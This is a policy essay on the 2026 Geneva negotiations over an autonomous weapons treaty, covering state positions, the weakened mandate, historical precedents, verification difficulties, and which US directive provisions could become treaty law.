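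Campaigners call 2026 the fourteenth year of talks on autonomous weapons. The Group of Governmental Experts produced its guiding principles in 2018 and 2019. In 2023 the parties asked it to formulate the elements of a possible instrument, and it delivered them in September 2026. The parties then had to decide what to do with them.

### How many states want a treaty?

The treaty's supporters are much stronger in the United Nations General Assembly, where a majority decides. On 29 October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member, asked the CCW's parties to start negotiating "an instrument" on these weapons. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained.

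An "instrument" can be a political document, so a government that opposes new law could support the resolution, and the 163 votes in favour were not necessarily all for a treaty. The committee also asked the CCW to do the negotiating, so the five states it had just outvoted could object in Geneva if they were parties to the CCW.

The number of supporting states falls as the question becomes more precise. Løvold cites 130 countries that have signalled support for a new treaty. Halfway through the November conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but the legal news service Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. On 22 October, fifty states including Ireland, Italy, Brazil, Mexico, France and Germany called for a strict negotiating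 mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), another summary of the Guardian's reporting. Only about a dozen supported finishing a draft within a year.

These counts are not strictly comparable, because every UN member can vote in the First Committee, fewer states belong to the CCW, and campaigners compiled some of the lists. Still, governments risk very little by expressing general support for a treaty, and more by backing a short deadline. Nobody can yet count the states that would ratify, because there is no text for them to consider.

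### Three plans for Geneva

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had submitted the most ambitious plan in October, under which the group of experts would negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and present a draft protocol that year. The seven states listed no prohibitions, but they wanted the group to build on the elements agreed in September. In a working paper of 13 November, they argued that delegates should settle the remaining questions while negotiating rather than repeat the same discussion.

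Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the responsible committee, proposed a slower timetable on 23 October. The United States submitted a very different plan on 4 November. The table compares both proposals with the mandate the parties adopted.

| Plan | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A draft protocol | 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
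| Schialer | A draft protocol | 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | A document without legal force | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 days a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument whose legal status is undecided | 2028 | 10 days a year |

### The conference of 16 to 21 November 2026

Russia began its obstruction before the conference opened. On 12 and 13 November its delegates stopped two annual CCW meetings, on mines and on explosive remnants of war, from adopting an agenda. They wanted a rule that observer organisations could speak only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner", and that the chair must stop all the observers if any party complained of a breach. The rule was aimed at the European Union, an observer since 1995, which had used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Ireland called the rule "a prospective veto" over what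 observers could say, and the United States also objected.

On Monday 16 November, Russia blocked the review conference's agenda, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, so they could not formally review how the convention was working, and they negotiated the mandate largely behind closed doors.

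The best account of those negotiations is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). A clear majority had supported Schialer's plan early in the week. The mandate then became weaker with almost every draft:

- By Thursday evening, delegates had put all the operative parts in square brackets, the sign that a text is not agreed. One suggestion was to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate".
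- On Friday afternoon a new draft called for a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain, since the CCW is already a framework.
- That night the protocol became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol". Later drafts dropped the presumption.
- At about two in the morning the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".
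- By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

Løvold publishes with Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and he relied on what delegates told him about closed meetings. But his account ends with the words the parties adopted. It also fits the Reuters report that The News International published as *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), which describes hours of argument over a few words before the talks ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday.

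Under the mandate, the experts must draft an instrument that specifies how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement that law. They must also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. In their 2028 report, they must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. They will meet on 1–5 March and 30 August–3 September 2027, and for ten more days in 2028. Since they must also adopt their report by consensus, any party that objected to a protocol in 2026 can object to recommending one in 2028.

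The Swiss foreign ministry and its ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward" and noted that the consensus rule had prevented an immediate treaty mandate. Their description of the result is defensible because the new mandate covers the instrument itself, while the previous one covered only elements of an instrument. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said it "regrets" the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the senior UN disarmament official, allowed for both views, speaking of a glass "half full or half empty" in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

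In October, Stop Killer Robots had urged states to refuse any mandate that left the outcome open, calling such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources". Any of the treaty's supporters could have rejected this mandate, but none did. One diplomat from their side told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

### How much of this was Russia's doing?

Løvold's title blames Russia and the United States equally, but diplomats told the Guardian that the Russians were filibustering and not acting in good faith, while the Americans were looking for wording that everyone could accept.

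Both descriptions may be accurate. The American delegation wanted a text without legal force but had little need to obstruct a treaty mandate while Russia was doing so, so the events of that week cannot show whether the United States would have blocked the mandate alone. Its working paper and its October vote suggest that it might have. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) had reported that both countries were resisting international rules in September. Even if Russia changed its position, the treaty's supporters would still have to persuade the United States.

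### What the opponents say

The American working paper argues for a non-binding document because states could revise it as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it immediately, without waiting for ratification. The Americans added that weapons with autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armies use them properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. According to the Guardian, the United States largely favours leaving each state to impose its own controls in line with the law of war. It would therefore prefer more national policies like Directive 3000.09 to a treaty.

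The argument about revision is serious, because the White House has ordered a yearly review of the directive and 128 governments could not amend a protocol at that pace. The argument about speed is much weaker, because the first version of the American document would have been due about a year after Schialer's draft protocol and two years after the seven states' draft. A protocol would need ratifications before it took legal effect, but a government that liked the draft could start applying it immediately, as it could with a political document. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty within fifteen months.

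Russia holds that existing law already governs autonomous weapons. In a 2024 working paper cited by Jurist, it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests and stay within the consensus framework. The head of its delegation reportedly said in November that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to "negotiations" of any kind. Løvold reports suspicions that this was a tactic. Even so, the wording mattered little to Russia's decision, because no compromise on the protocol's contents could have satisfied a delegation that was unable to accept negotiations.

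Israel also opposed a timetable for a binding text. A treaty that listed compulsory measures would threaten the flexibility its delegates had defended in September. Britain did not join the 22 October call and has argued that existing law is a sufficient basis for regulation.

Japan's objection, by contrast, concerns who would be bound. In a statement to the United Nations in May 2024, its government said that it did not intend to develop lethal weapons that operate without human involvement, but it asked for "effective" rules rather than legally binding ones. It argued that in a severe security environment, rules work only if all the relevant states take part, including those with the most advanced technology. Russia and North Korea voted against the October resolution and China abstained, so a treaty might bind Japan but not these three neighbours.

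### The supporters, and the states in between

Supporters of a treaty argue that governments wrote the laws of war to govern human decisions, not automated targeting. They also think time is short. Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer said, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," and Brazil reminded delegates in another statement that armies were already using these weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations.

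The ICRC has the most specific demands. In a working paper for the conference, it complained that the experts had agreed only on general principles of existing law, not on what to prohibit or restrict. It wanted a protocol to ban autonomous weapons that target people and autonomous weapons whose behaviour their users cannot predict. The second ban had broad support in the expert group, but states left it out of the September text. During the conference, the ICRC again urged states to preserve "meaningful human control" (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026).

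The positions of some important governments are less clear. The Guardian listed France and Germany among the countries that resisted a new law in November and preferred a non-binding agreement, but a few weeks earlier it had counted both among the fifty that wanted a strict negotiating mandate. France had also called the September text a sufficient basis for a mandate to ban fully autonomous weapons and regulate others. The October statement was a public commitment, so it is probably the better guide to their policy. Both governments may have been ready to accept less once it was clear that Russia would not change its position. But the ban France describes would restrict it little, because its ministry defines a fully autonomous weapon so narrowly that few armies want one.

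In September, China's delegates argued for keeping human "control" at the centre of the text. China abstained in October, then in November reportedly expressed support for a new protocol, or at least openness to one. It is hard to know how serious China is while other states are certain to object. A government can look constructive at no risk if it expects Russia and the United States to block the negotiations anyway.

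American officials said that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed human control over autonomous weapons in the week of the conference. Their discussion may matter more than anything said in Geneva, since the treaty on biological weapons became possible once the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in 1971. But the United States had already given up biological weapons by then, and neither China nor the United States has given up autonomous weapons.

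Ukraine was also reported to support or be willing to accept a new protocol, although it is fighting a war in which autonomous weapons are spreading. This position fits its military interests quite well, because a protocol adopted by consensus would need Russia's acquiescence, and Ukraine could decide later whether to join.

### How the politics differed in 1874 and 1899

| | Brussels, 1874 | The Hague, 1899 | Geneva, 2026 |
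|---|---|---|---|
| Who called the conference | Alexander II of Russia | Nicholas II of Russia | The CCW's parties, who hold a review conference every five years |
| How many states belonged | 15, all European | 26 | 128 |
| Could one state stop the rest? | It could refuse to ratify, and all of them did | No; delegates voted on the weapons bans, and a state that disagreed could decline to join | Yes, at every stage |
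| What the main military powers hoped to gain | Limits on irregular fighters and clear rights for an occupying army | Much the same; Russia also wanted to slow the growth of armaments | Chiefly the freedom to develop new weapons |
| Result | A text without legal force | Binding conventions and declarations | Two more years of talks |

Russia has changed sides most completely. It sponsored the code of land warfare twice over twenty-five years and had its own lawyer write the drafts, but in 2026 its delegation refused to accept the word "negotiate". The American position has changed less. The United States issued the Lieber Code and then left the treaty to others, but did nothing to stop them. Today it has the best-known national rules on autonomous weapons, and it came to Geneva with a plan for avoiding a treaty.

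Lieber's rules did not need an American sponsor because Russia took up the project. No comparable power has offered to do so for autonomous weapons, which is a serious obstacle to repeating that history. Brazil is the largest of the seven states that proposed negotiations, and none of them leads the development of these weapons.

The interests of large and small states have also reversed. In 1874 Belgium resisted the limits that the great powers wanted on who could fight, but in 2026 it was one of the seven. Its position has been consistent in one sense, because the rules it opposed would have favoured strong armies and the rules it now supports would restrain them. The treaty's supporters now make much the same argument to Russia that the Russian jurist Martens made to the Belgians in 1899, that a lack of rules would help the strong.

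Delegates at The Hague adopted the ban on expanding bullets against the votes of Britain and the United States, and Britain later joined it. Under the CCW's consensus practice, either country could have blocked the ban, which proved the most durable of the three weapons declarations. Voting did not guarantee success, since the ban on gas shells failed, but it allowed a majority to set a standard that a reluctant power could accept later.

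Nineteenth-century governments could also obstruct without a formal veto. Britain kept war at sea off the agenda at Brussels, and its refusal to continue the talks in 1875 helped prevent the draft from becoming a binding treaty. Russia's obstruction of the agenda in November 2026 was cruder, but it also relied on other governments wanting Russia to participate.

In 1899 Martens saved the code with a clause that left open whether people under occupation could lawfully rise up. The treaty bound its parties on everything else. In 2026 the diplomats in Geneva also reached agreement by leaving a question open, but that question was whether there would be a treaty.

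In 1874 army officers and their legal advisers did much of the drafting in private, and the public learned of it from leaked minutes. Today campaigners and the Red Cross attend as observers, count the votes and publish the drafts within hours. They also commission polls, and one for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, found that 94 per cent of British respondents were in favour.

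Campaigners have made it more embarrassing for a government to object, but Russia and the United States did not change their positions in November. The officers of 1874 had the trust of their own armies, which the campaigners lack. Ministers had reason to believe soldiers who said a rule was workable. Some former military officials now favour a new process outside the CCW, according to Reuters, but no serving general staff of a major power has publicly taken up the cause.

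### A treaty made outside the CCW

The treaty's supporters could move negotiations out of the CCW in two ways. The General Assembly could vote to open negotiations for all UN members, or a group of governments could invite others to their own conference, as Canada did for landmines in 1996. Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, wants Norway and other countries to start preparing a "parallel process" modelled on the landmine treaty. She said before the November conference that she would be "very surprised" if Russia and the United States accepted any legal restrictions in the CCW.

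Either route would remove the veto, so delegates could vote on the bans the ICRC wants. An Assembly process would also admit states outside the CCW. Their exclusion from the November talks caused such anger that the Egyptian delegation shouted at the chair.

The drawback, as Japan has objected, is that a treaty binds only its members, and the governments most likely to stay out are among those developing the weapons. This may not matter to a country with no hostile neighbour, just as Belgium gave up little by renouncing mines. But Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have left the landmine treaty, and they would probably hesitate to give up a weapon that Russia kept. Ukraine is willing to accept a protocol within the CCW, but this is weak evidence that it would join a treaty without Russia.

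Such a treaty could still do some good. Its members would have to follow common rules, and their companies might have to stop making or exporting whatever it prohibited. It would also give non-members a standard to imitate, as the landmine ban did for a time. A treaty that prohibited autonomous attacks on people but allowed supervised defences against missiles would restrict a frontline state much less than the landmine treaty did.

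The treaty's effect would depend heavily on which middle powers joined. France and Germany have large arms industries and belong to NATO, so their membership would affect what the alliance could build and use together. Without them, the members would mainly be states that had no plans to use the prohibited weapons. The fifty governments that signed the October statement are therefore a better guide to the treaty's prospects than the 163 that voted in New York. But even those fifty asked for negotiations inside the CCW and did not commit to leaving it.

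The new mandate makes it harder, for now, to leave the CCW and negotiate a separate treaty. A government that is unsure about such a treaty can reasonably say it should wait for the experts' recommendations in 2028, and that delay helps opponents whatever the experts recommend. But supporters also have a date to work toward. They could spend the two years drafting their own text and finding a government willing to host a conference, so that Russia and the United States would have to consider what happens if they object again. In the 1996 landmine talks, by contrast, the CCW's parties had already settled for weak restrictions before Canada issued its invitation, and the larger powers had little chance to reconsider.

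## Do autonomous weapons lend themselves to rules of the Lieber kind?

Lieber's rules covered how soldiers treated people they could see, while Directive 3000.09 covers how the Pentagon designs, tests and approves machines. A lieutenant who shot a prisoner in 1863 usually had witnesses, but a drone crew may only have to change a software setting to let its weapon attack without human approval, and people outside the unit may never know. How much this matters for a treaty depends partly on what armies are using now.

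### Autonomy in recent fighting

Most autonomous weapons in service are defensive. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) reports that armies generally use them against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians. An operator almost always watches them and can intervene. According to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026), no army was known to have used a fully autonomous weapon against people by August 2026.

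Attack drones are far more common, but their numbers are a poor measure of autonomy. CSIS estimates that drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine. In October 2025 Russia launched roughly 5,300 Shahed-type drones in its campaign against Ukrainian cities, compared with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles. A Shahed normally flies to coordinates entered beforehand, so it does not select its own target. The small drones that pilots steer through a camera need even more human attention, and a typical strike involves three to six people.

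Armies want more autonomy because crews are scarce and jamming cuts the radio link. In February 2025 Russia began using the V2U, a drone that can find, select and attack a target with no operator, according to Ukrainian intelligence reports cited by Just Security. CSIS first says that nobody has fielded complete autonomy and that Russia has come closest, but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The V2U can probably complete an attack alone, but there is no reliable count of how often it has done so.

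Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, combined human control with autonomous functions. Operators chose the groups of targets on their screens, but each drone could continue after losing its signal, pick out targets by computer vision and detonate on impact. Autonomy has spread more slowly on the ground. PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reported in August 2026 that Ukraine had used robotic vehicles mainly to carry supplies and evacuate people.

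### Checking a setting in software

Reciprocity enforced much of Lieber's law. In the privateer dispute of 1861, each side knew which of its officers the other was threatening to hang, and could see whether the other gave way. The Brussels drafters of 1874 also made the status of fighters visible, by requiring them to wear an emblem recognisable at a distance and carry their arms openly.

A drone carries no outward sign of whether a person decided to attack. Anduril's Altius leaves that decision to an operator, but it would look the same in the air and do the same damage if the operator had no say. A strike after jamming has cut a drone's link is only a clue, because the drone must be guiding itself but a person may still have chosen the target. People chose the targets for the Spiderweb drones, which could also guide themselves after losing their link. Engineers who examine a captured drone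 may learn what its software can do but not which mode the crew used.

Such disputes can last for years, as an older case from Libya shows. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones attacking convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously, but the manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a person is meant to carry out the strike. When an army is accused of killing prisoners, the argument is usually about whether it happened, but in Libya people could agree that a strike had happened and still not know whether it would have broken a rule about human control.

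Such uncertainty weakens reciprocity. A government that suspects its enemy of switching off human approval has a reason to do the same. If the suspicion is wrong, the enemy can hardly disprove it without revealing how its weapons work. Lieber allowed retaliation only after careful inquiry, but with these weapons investigators might have no evidence to examine.

The United Nations definition would help a little because it depends on what a weapon can do, which an engineer could test on a captured one. But a ban on every weapon that meets the definition would also cover missile defences and drones that armies use under supervision, and few governments would accept it. If a treaty allowed such weapons under conditions, compliance would again depend on how each crew had used them.

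Several proposals would make it easier to reconstruct how autonomous weapons were used. Besides its repository of incidents, the US Senate committee's draft would have weapons record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, as Liang reports. The December 2025 rolling text of the GGE on LAWS includes a duty to investigate and report possible violations through "effective internal mechanisms". It also encourages governments to share their practices on weapons reviews, but only voluntarily and subject to military and commercial secrecy. Stop Killer Robots wanted every provision that prevents harm, including weapons reviews, to become a legal requirement.

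Good records would help an army discipline its own officers and might help a court convict one. They would help an enemy much less, because it would see only what the other government released. The December text provides for no outside inspectors. The group's draft report of July 2026 required traceability, but states cut that in September. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye also put on record that nothing in the final report should oblige a government to share source code or training data. Publishing summaries of weapons reviews would show which weapons an army had approved, but not how a crew used them in a particular attack.

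States can agree to a treaty that is hard to verify. They banned biological weapons without inspections, though the Soviet Union cheated for years. Autonomous weapons are a harder case because governments expect them to be useful in battle, which makes them more tempted to cheat and more afraid that others will.

### Where the weapon begins and ends

Suppose a program combines video from dozens of drones, ranks fifty vehicles as targets and assigns a drone to each. An officer approves the list in a minute, and the drones attack. Under the Pentagon's directive, each drone is semi-autonomous because an operator has selected its target. The program that found the vehicles is not a weapon, so the directive's rules do not apply to it. The ICRC wants much stricter rules than the Pentagon, but its definition of autonomous weapons also excludes software that supports human decisions.

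Armies already depend on software of this general kind. Ukraine uses about 400 types of drone and coordinates them through Delta, which began in 2016 as a digital map made by volunteers. Delta now draws on drones, commercial satellites, acoustic sensors and reports that civilians send through a chatbot. In March 2026 the Pentagon made its targeting software, the Maven Smart System, a formal programme with a permanent place in its plans.

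CSIS argues that lethal decisions are increasingly made in this software, and that the Pentagon should include it in the definition of an autonomous weapon. Its proposed definition covers "any agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether the agent is inside a munition or commands one. This would close a gap once software can order a strike by itself, which CSIS expects soon. The definition would probably not cover the program in the example, since the officer still has to approve the list. CSIS also writes that the directive should apply to any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, a far wider category that could include a program that only plans routes or sorts satellite images.

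Just Security would keep the Pentagon's categories and clarify how they apply to new cases. Its example is what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan and carry out several steps of an operation and propose courses of action to commanders. It also warns that autonomy may come to lie more in a network of connected platforms than in any single weapon. Clarification would be enough for today's drones, but a definition built around one weapon would be hard to apply to a network that shares the work of finding, choosing and striking a target.

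The officer with a minute for fifty vehicles has little more than a second for each. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The officer would still comply with a treaty that required only approval. A treaty that required real judgment would have to address how much time and information the officer had, neither of which an enemy could observe.

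The most workable approach is probably to keep the definition of the weapon narrow and write a separate duty covering software that proposes targets. Governments have spent years on the current definition, and widening it would reopen most of the old arguments.

### Rules under yearly review

Prisoners in 1899 needed food, medical care and protection from their captors, just as they had in 1863. Lieber's articles on prisoners were still suitable for a treaty thirty-six years later because the problem had hardly changed.

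Spending on autonomous weapons has changed much faster. The Pentagon set up its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million, then requested about $54 billion for it for 2027, roughly 240 times as much. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new military command for autonomous warfare. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. If both timetables hold, it will be operating before the experts in Geneva recommend in 2028 whether their rules should be binding.

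Customary law can hardly form when states change their practice every year and keep much of it secret. The White House has good technical reasons for ordering yearly reviews of the American directive, but they may leave a foreign lawyer with no settled American practice to cite, only the directive's latest version.

Rapid technical change is a weaker objection to a treaty than it seems, because details become outdated much sooner than principles. A rule about a particular sensor might last two years, while a rule that somebody must be able to switch the weapon off could last for decades. Treaties can also put details in an annex. The technical annex to the CCW's 1996 protocol on mines, for example, requires at least nine in ten of certain scattered mines to destroy themselves within 30 days.

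Waiting is also risky, because states could converge on looser practice than they have now. Anderson and colleagues hoped in 2014 that states would converge on good practice before writing it into a treaty. Custom based on what most armies do with autonomous weapons today would favour supervised weapons that strike military objects away from civilians. The ICRC fears that these limits are eroding as armies develop swarms and offensive weapons and attack a wider range of targets.

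### Companies with rules of their own

The Pentagon now buys AI models from companies that set terms of use, whereas Lieber did not have to consider whether a rifle maker would object to how the Union army used its rifles. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using them in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance.

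The Pentagon retaliated in February and March, and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) describes two court cases that followed. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The company asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

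Anthropic's terms prohibited something the directive allows with senior approval, so a private contract was stricter than government policy. Such a contract is a poor substitute for law because it binds only one customer, the company can change it, and the customer can go to a competitor. CSIS, discussing dependence on suppliers in general, argues that the government should own the software that coordinates its drones, as it owns its nuclear arsenal, so that a chief executive's decision cannot disrupt it. That would make the army more secure, but it would also remove one of the few outside checks on how the army uses the software.

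A treaty would bind governments, and they could bind their companies by law. Getting the information needed to review a weapon is harder, because the reviewing official needs to understand its AI model and the supplier may be the only one who does. The rolling text lets states withhold proprietary information when they exchange practices, so commercial secrecy adds to military secrecy.

### The case that existing law is enough

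Article 23 of the Hague Regulations forbids killing anyone who has surrendered, and people can apply this rule without defining an autonomous weapon or reading its software. If a munition kills a surrendering soldier, his government can hold the state that launched it responsible under article 3 of the 1907 convention, whatever operating mode the crew had chosen. Breaking a rule of conduct also leaves visible evidence, such as the body, the place and the white flag.

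Such rules still apply to weapons invented after they were written. The ban on attacking undefended towns "by whatever means" covers drones as well as balloons, whereas a rule that mentioned only balloons would not cover drones.

The ICRC's reading of the law strengthens this case. The ICRC holds that an attack begins when a person activates the weapon, and that this person must make sure in advance that every strike the weapon could make will be lawful, throughout the area and period in which it is active. A commander who cannot foresee the results must not launch the attack. On this reading, a person is always responsible, and some weapons are already illegal, such as one that keeps learning during an attack in ways its user can't predict.

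Schmitt's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013) gave the fullest early defence of existing law. It replied to Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons because they "would not only be unable to meet legal standards" but would also weaken other protections for civilians. Schmitt argued that any weapons unable to meet those standards were already unlawful, so a ban would add nothing.

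His main point was that a weapon can be lawful even though some ways of using it are not. Iraq's Scud missiles in the war of 1990–91 were too inaccurate to fire lawfully at military targets in cities, but Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert. Similarly, an autonomous weapon that cannot tell a civilian from a soldier could lawfully attack a tank formation in a remote desert, provided it could not wander elsewhere. But an autonomous weapon meant to attack people in cities would itself be illegal if it could not tell civilians from soldiers.

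Schmitt also rejected the assumption that human judgment is safer. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, believing it was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. In 1994 American pilots flew close past two American helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down. He argued that a ban would give up weapons that might make fewer such mistakes. The United States still makes a version of this argument, and Russia agrees that existing law is sufficient.

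One of Schmitt's objections to a ban was that it was premature, because no such weapon had "even left the drawing board". That claim is hard to maintain after the V2U, but the rest of his argument does not depend on it.

### Why the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch want more

Schmitt's answer to Human Rights Watch works well against the claim that no autonomous weapon could ever comply with the law. The ICRC makes a narrower claim. It agrees that existing law imposes strict limits but points out that governments disagree about what those limits are, and even about when an attack begins. If an attack begins only when the weapon's sensors find a target, rather than when someone activates the weapon, there may be no person making the legal assessment when the law requires one. A treaty could settle this, while separate national reviews could continue to differ.

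Surrender is the hardest example. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle may look much like one about to raise it, and a wounded man may move in ways no programmer foresaw. Armies do not agree on what a white flag means. The United States and Canada treat it as a wish to negotiate, but France and Belgium treat it as surrender. Schmitt's empty desert avoids the problem of civilians, but soldiers can still surrender there.

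The old rule on quarter also fits these weapons imperfectly. The Hague Regulations forbid a commander to declare that no quarter will be given, but a swarm that cannot recognise surrender could leave no survivors without any such declaration. The broader rule in Additional Protocol I also prohibits fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, and the ICRC thinks using such a swarm against people could violate it. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but the ICRC considers the ban on denying quarter binding on all states as customary law.

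Existing law is also better at assigning blame to a state than to an individual, since a commander may not have known what the weapon would select. Rights groups cited by The Irish Times expect this to make war crimes harder to prosecute. Human Rights Watch was mainly concerned with protecting civilians before any prosecution. Its *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that civilians would be left exposed to fast-advancing technology if states did not act in November.

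The ICRC believes that bans work best when states adopt them before armies use a weapon, and cites the bans on exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers in 1995. These are weak examples for autonomous weapons, because armies had much less need of either. The ICRC concedes that military powers have been reluctant to give up landmines and nuclear weapons before their adversaries do. They will probably also be reluctant to give up drones that work despite jamming.

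Schmitt is right that existing law can condemn the worst uses of these weapons, and his case is strongest for attacks on tanks, radars and missiles. It is much weaker for weapons that attack people, where a new rule would add most. The law protects anyone who surrenders, but it does not specify what a commander must do before using a weapon that may not detect a surrender.

### Which provisions could become treaty rules

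States have put engineering requirements in a treaty before. One of the Hague conventions of 1907 dealt with naval mines that explode on contact, which the ICRC regards as rudimentary autonomous weapons. It required drifting mines to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lost control of them, and anchored mines to become harmless if they broke loose. Another article banned laying mines off an enemy's coast with the sole aim of stopping merchant ships. A navy could evade that ban by claiming a second aim, but compliance with the engineering requirements depended only on whether the mines became harmless.

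The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 also uses features that an engineer can check. It does not count a weapon as a cluster munition if it has fewer than ten submunitions and each is designed to attack a single object, can destroy itself and has a backup that deactivates it. These examples suggest how the main provisions of Directive 3000.09 would fare in a treaty:

| Provision of the directive | Could it become a treaty rule? | Reason |
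|---|---|---|
| Legal review of each weapon | Yes | Parties to Additional Protocol I already have this duty. Publishing the reviews would be much harder to agree |
| Limits on the time and area of an attack | Yes | Armies already set such limits, and others can sometimes see when a weapon exceeds them |
| A way to switch the weapon off | Yes, with self-destruction as an alternative | Engineers can examine captured weapons, and the treaties on mines contain similar rules |
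| Realistic testing, trained operators and clear controls | Only as general duties | Governments would not reveal test results, so others could not judge the quality |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Yes, but it would have little effect alone | Each government would decide what was appropriate |
| Approval by three named officials | No, though a treaty could require senior approval | Every government has different offices |
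| Looser rules for weapons meant for semi-autonomous use | No | A government could change the intended use without changing the weapon |
| Waiver for urgent military need | Unlikely | Each party would judge its own urgency, usually in wartime |

Provisions would transfer best to a treaty if compliance with them leaves some trace in the weapon or in the attack. The Pentagon's internal procedure may do more to prevent accidents than any of these provisions, but it works because officials answer to the same secretary of defense, and states have no common superior.

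The rules most like Lieber's would specify what a weapon may attack, but the directive has no such rules that apply to all autonomous weapons. In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC asked states to restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. It contrasted these with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a day and then returns to ordinary service. After a strike, investigators could often tell a tank from a bus without seeing the weapon's code. Earlier drafts of the rolling text contained this restriction, but it was gone by the summer of 2026.
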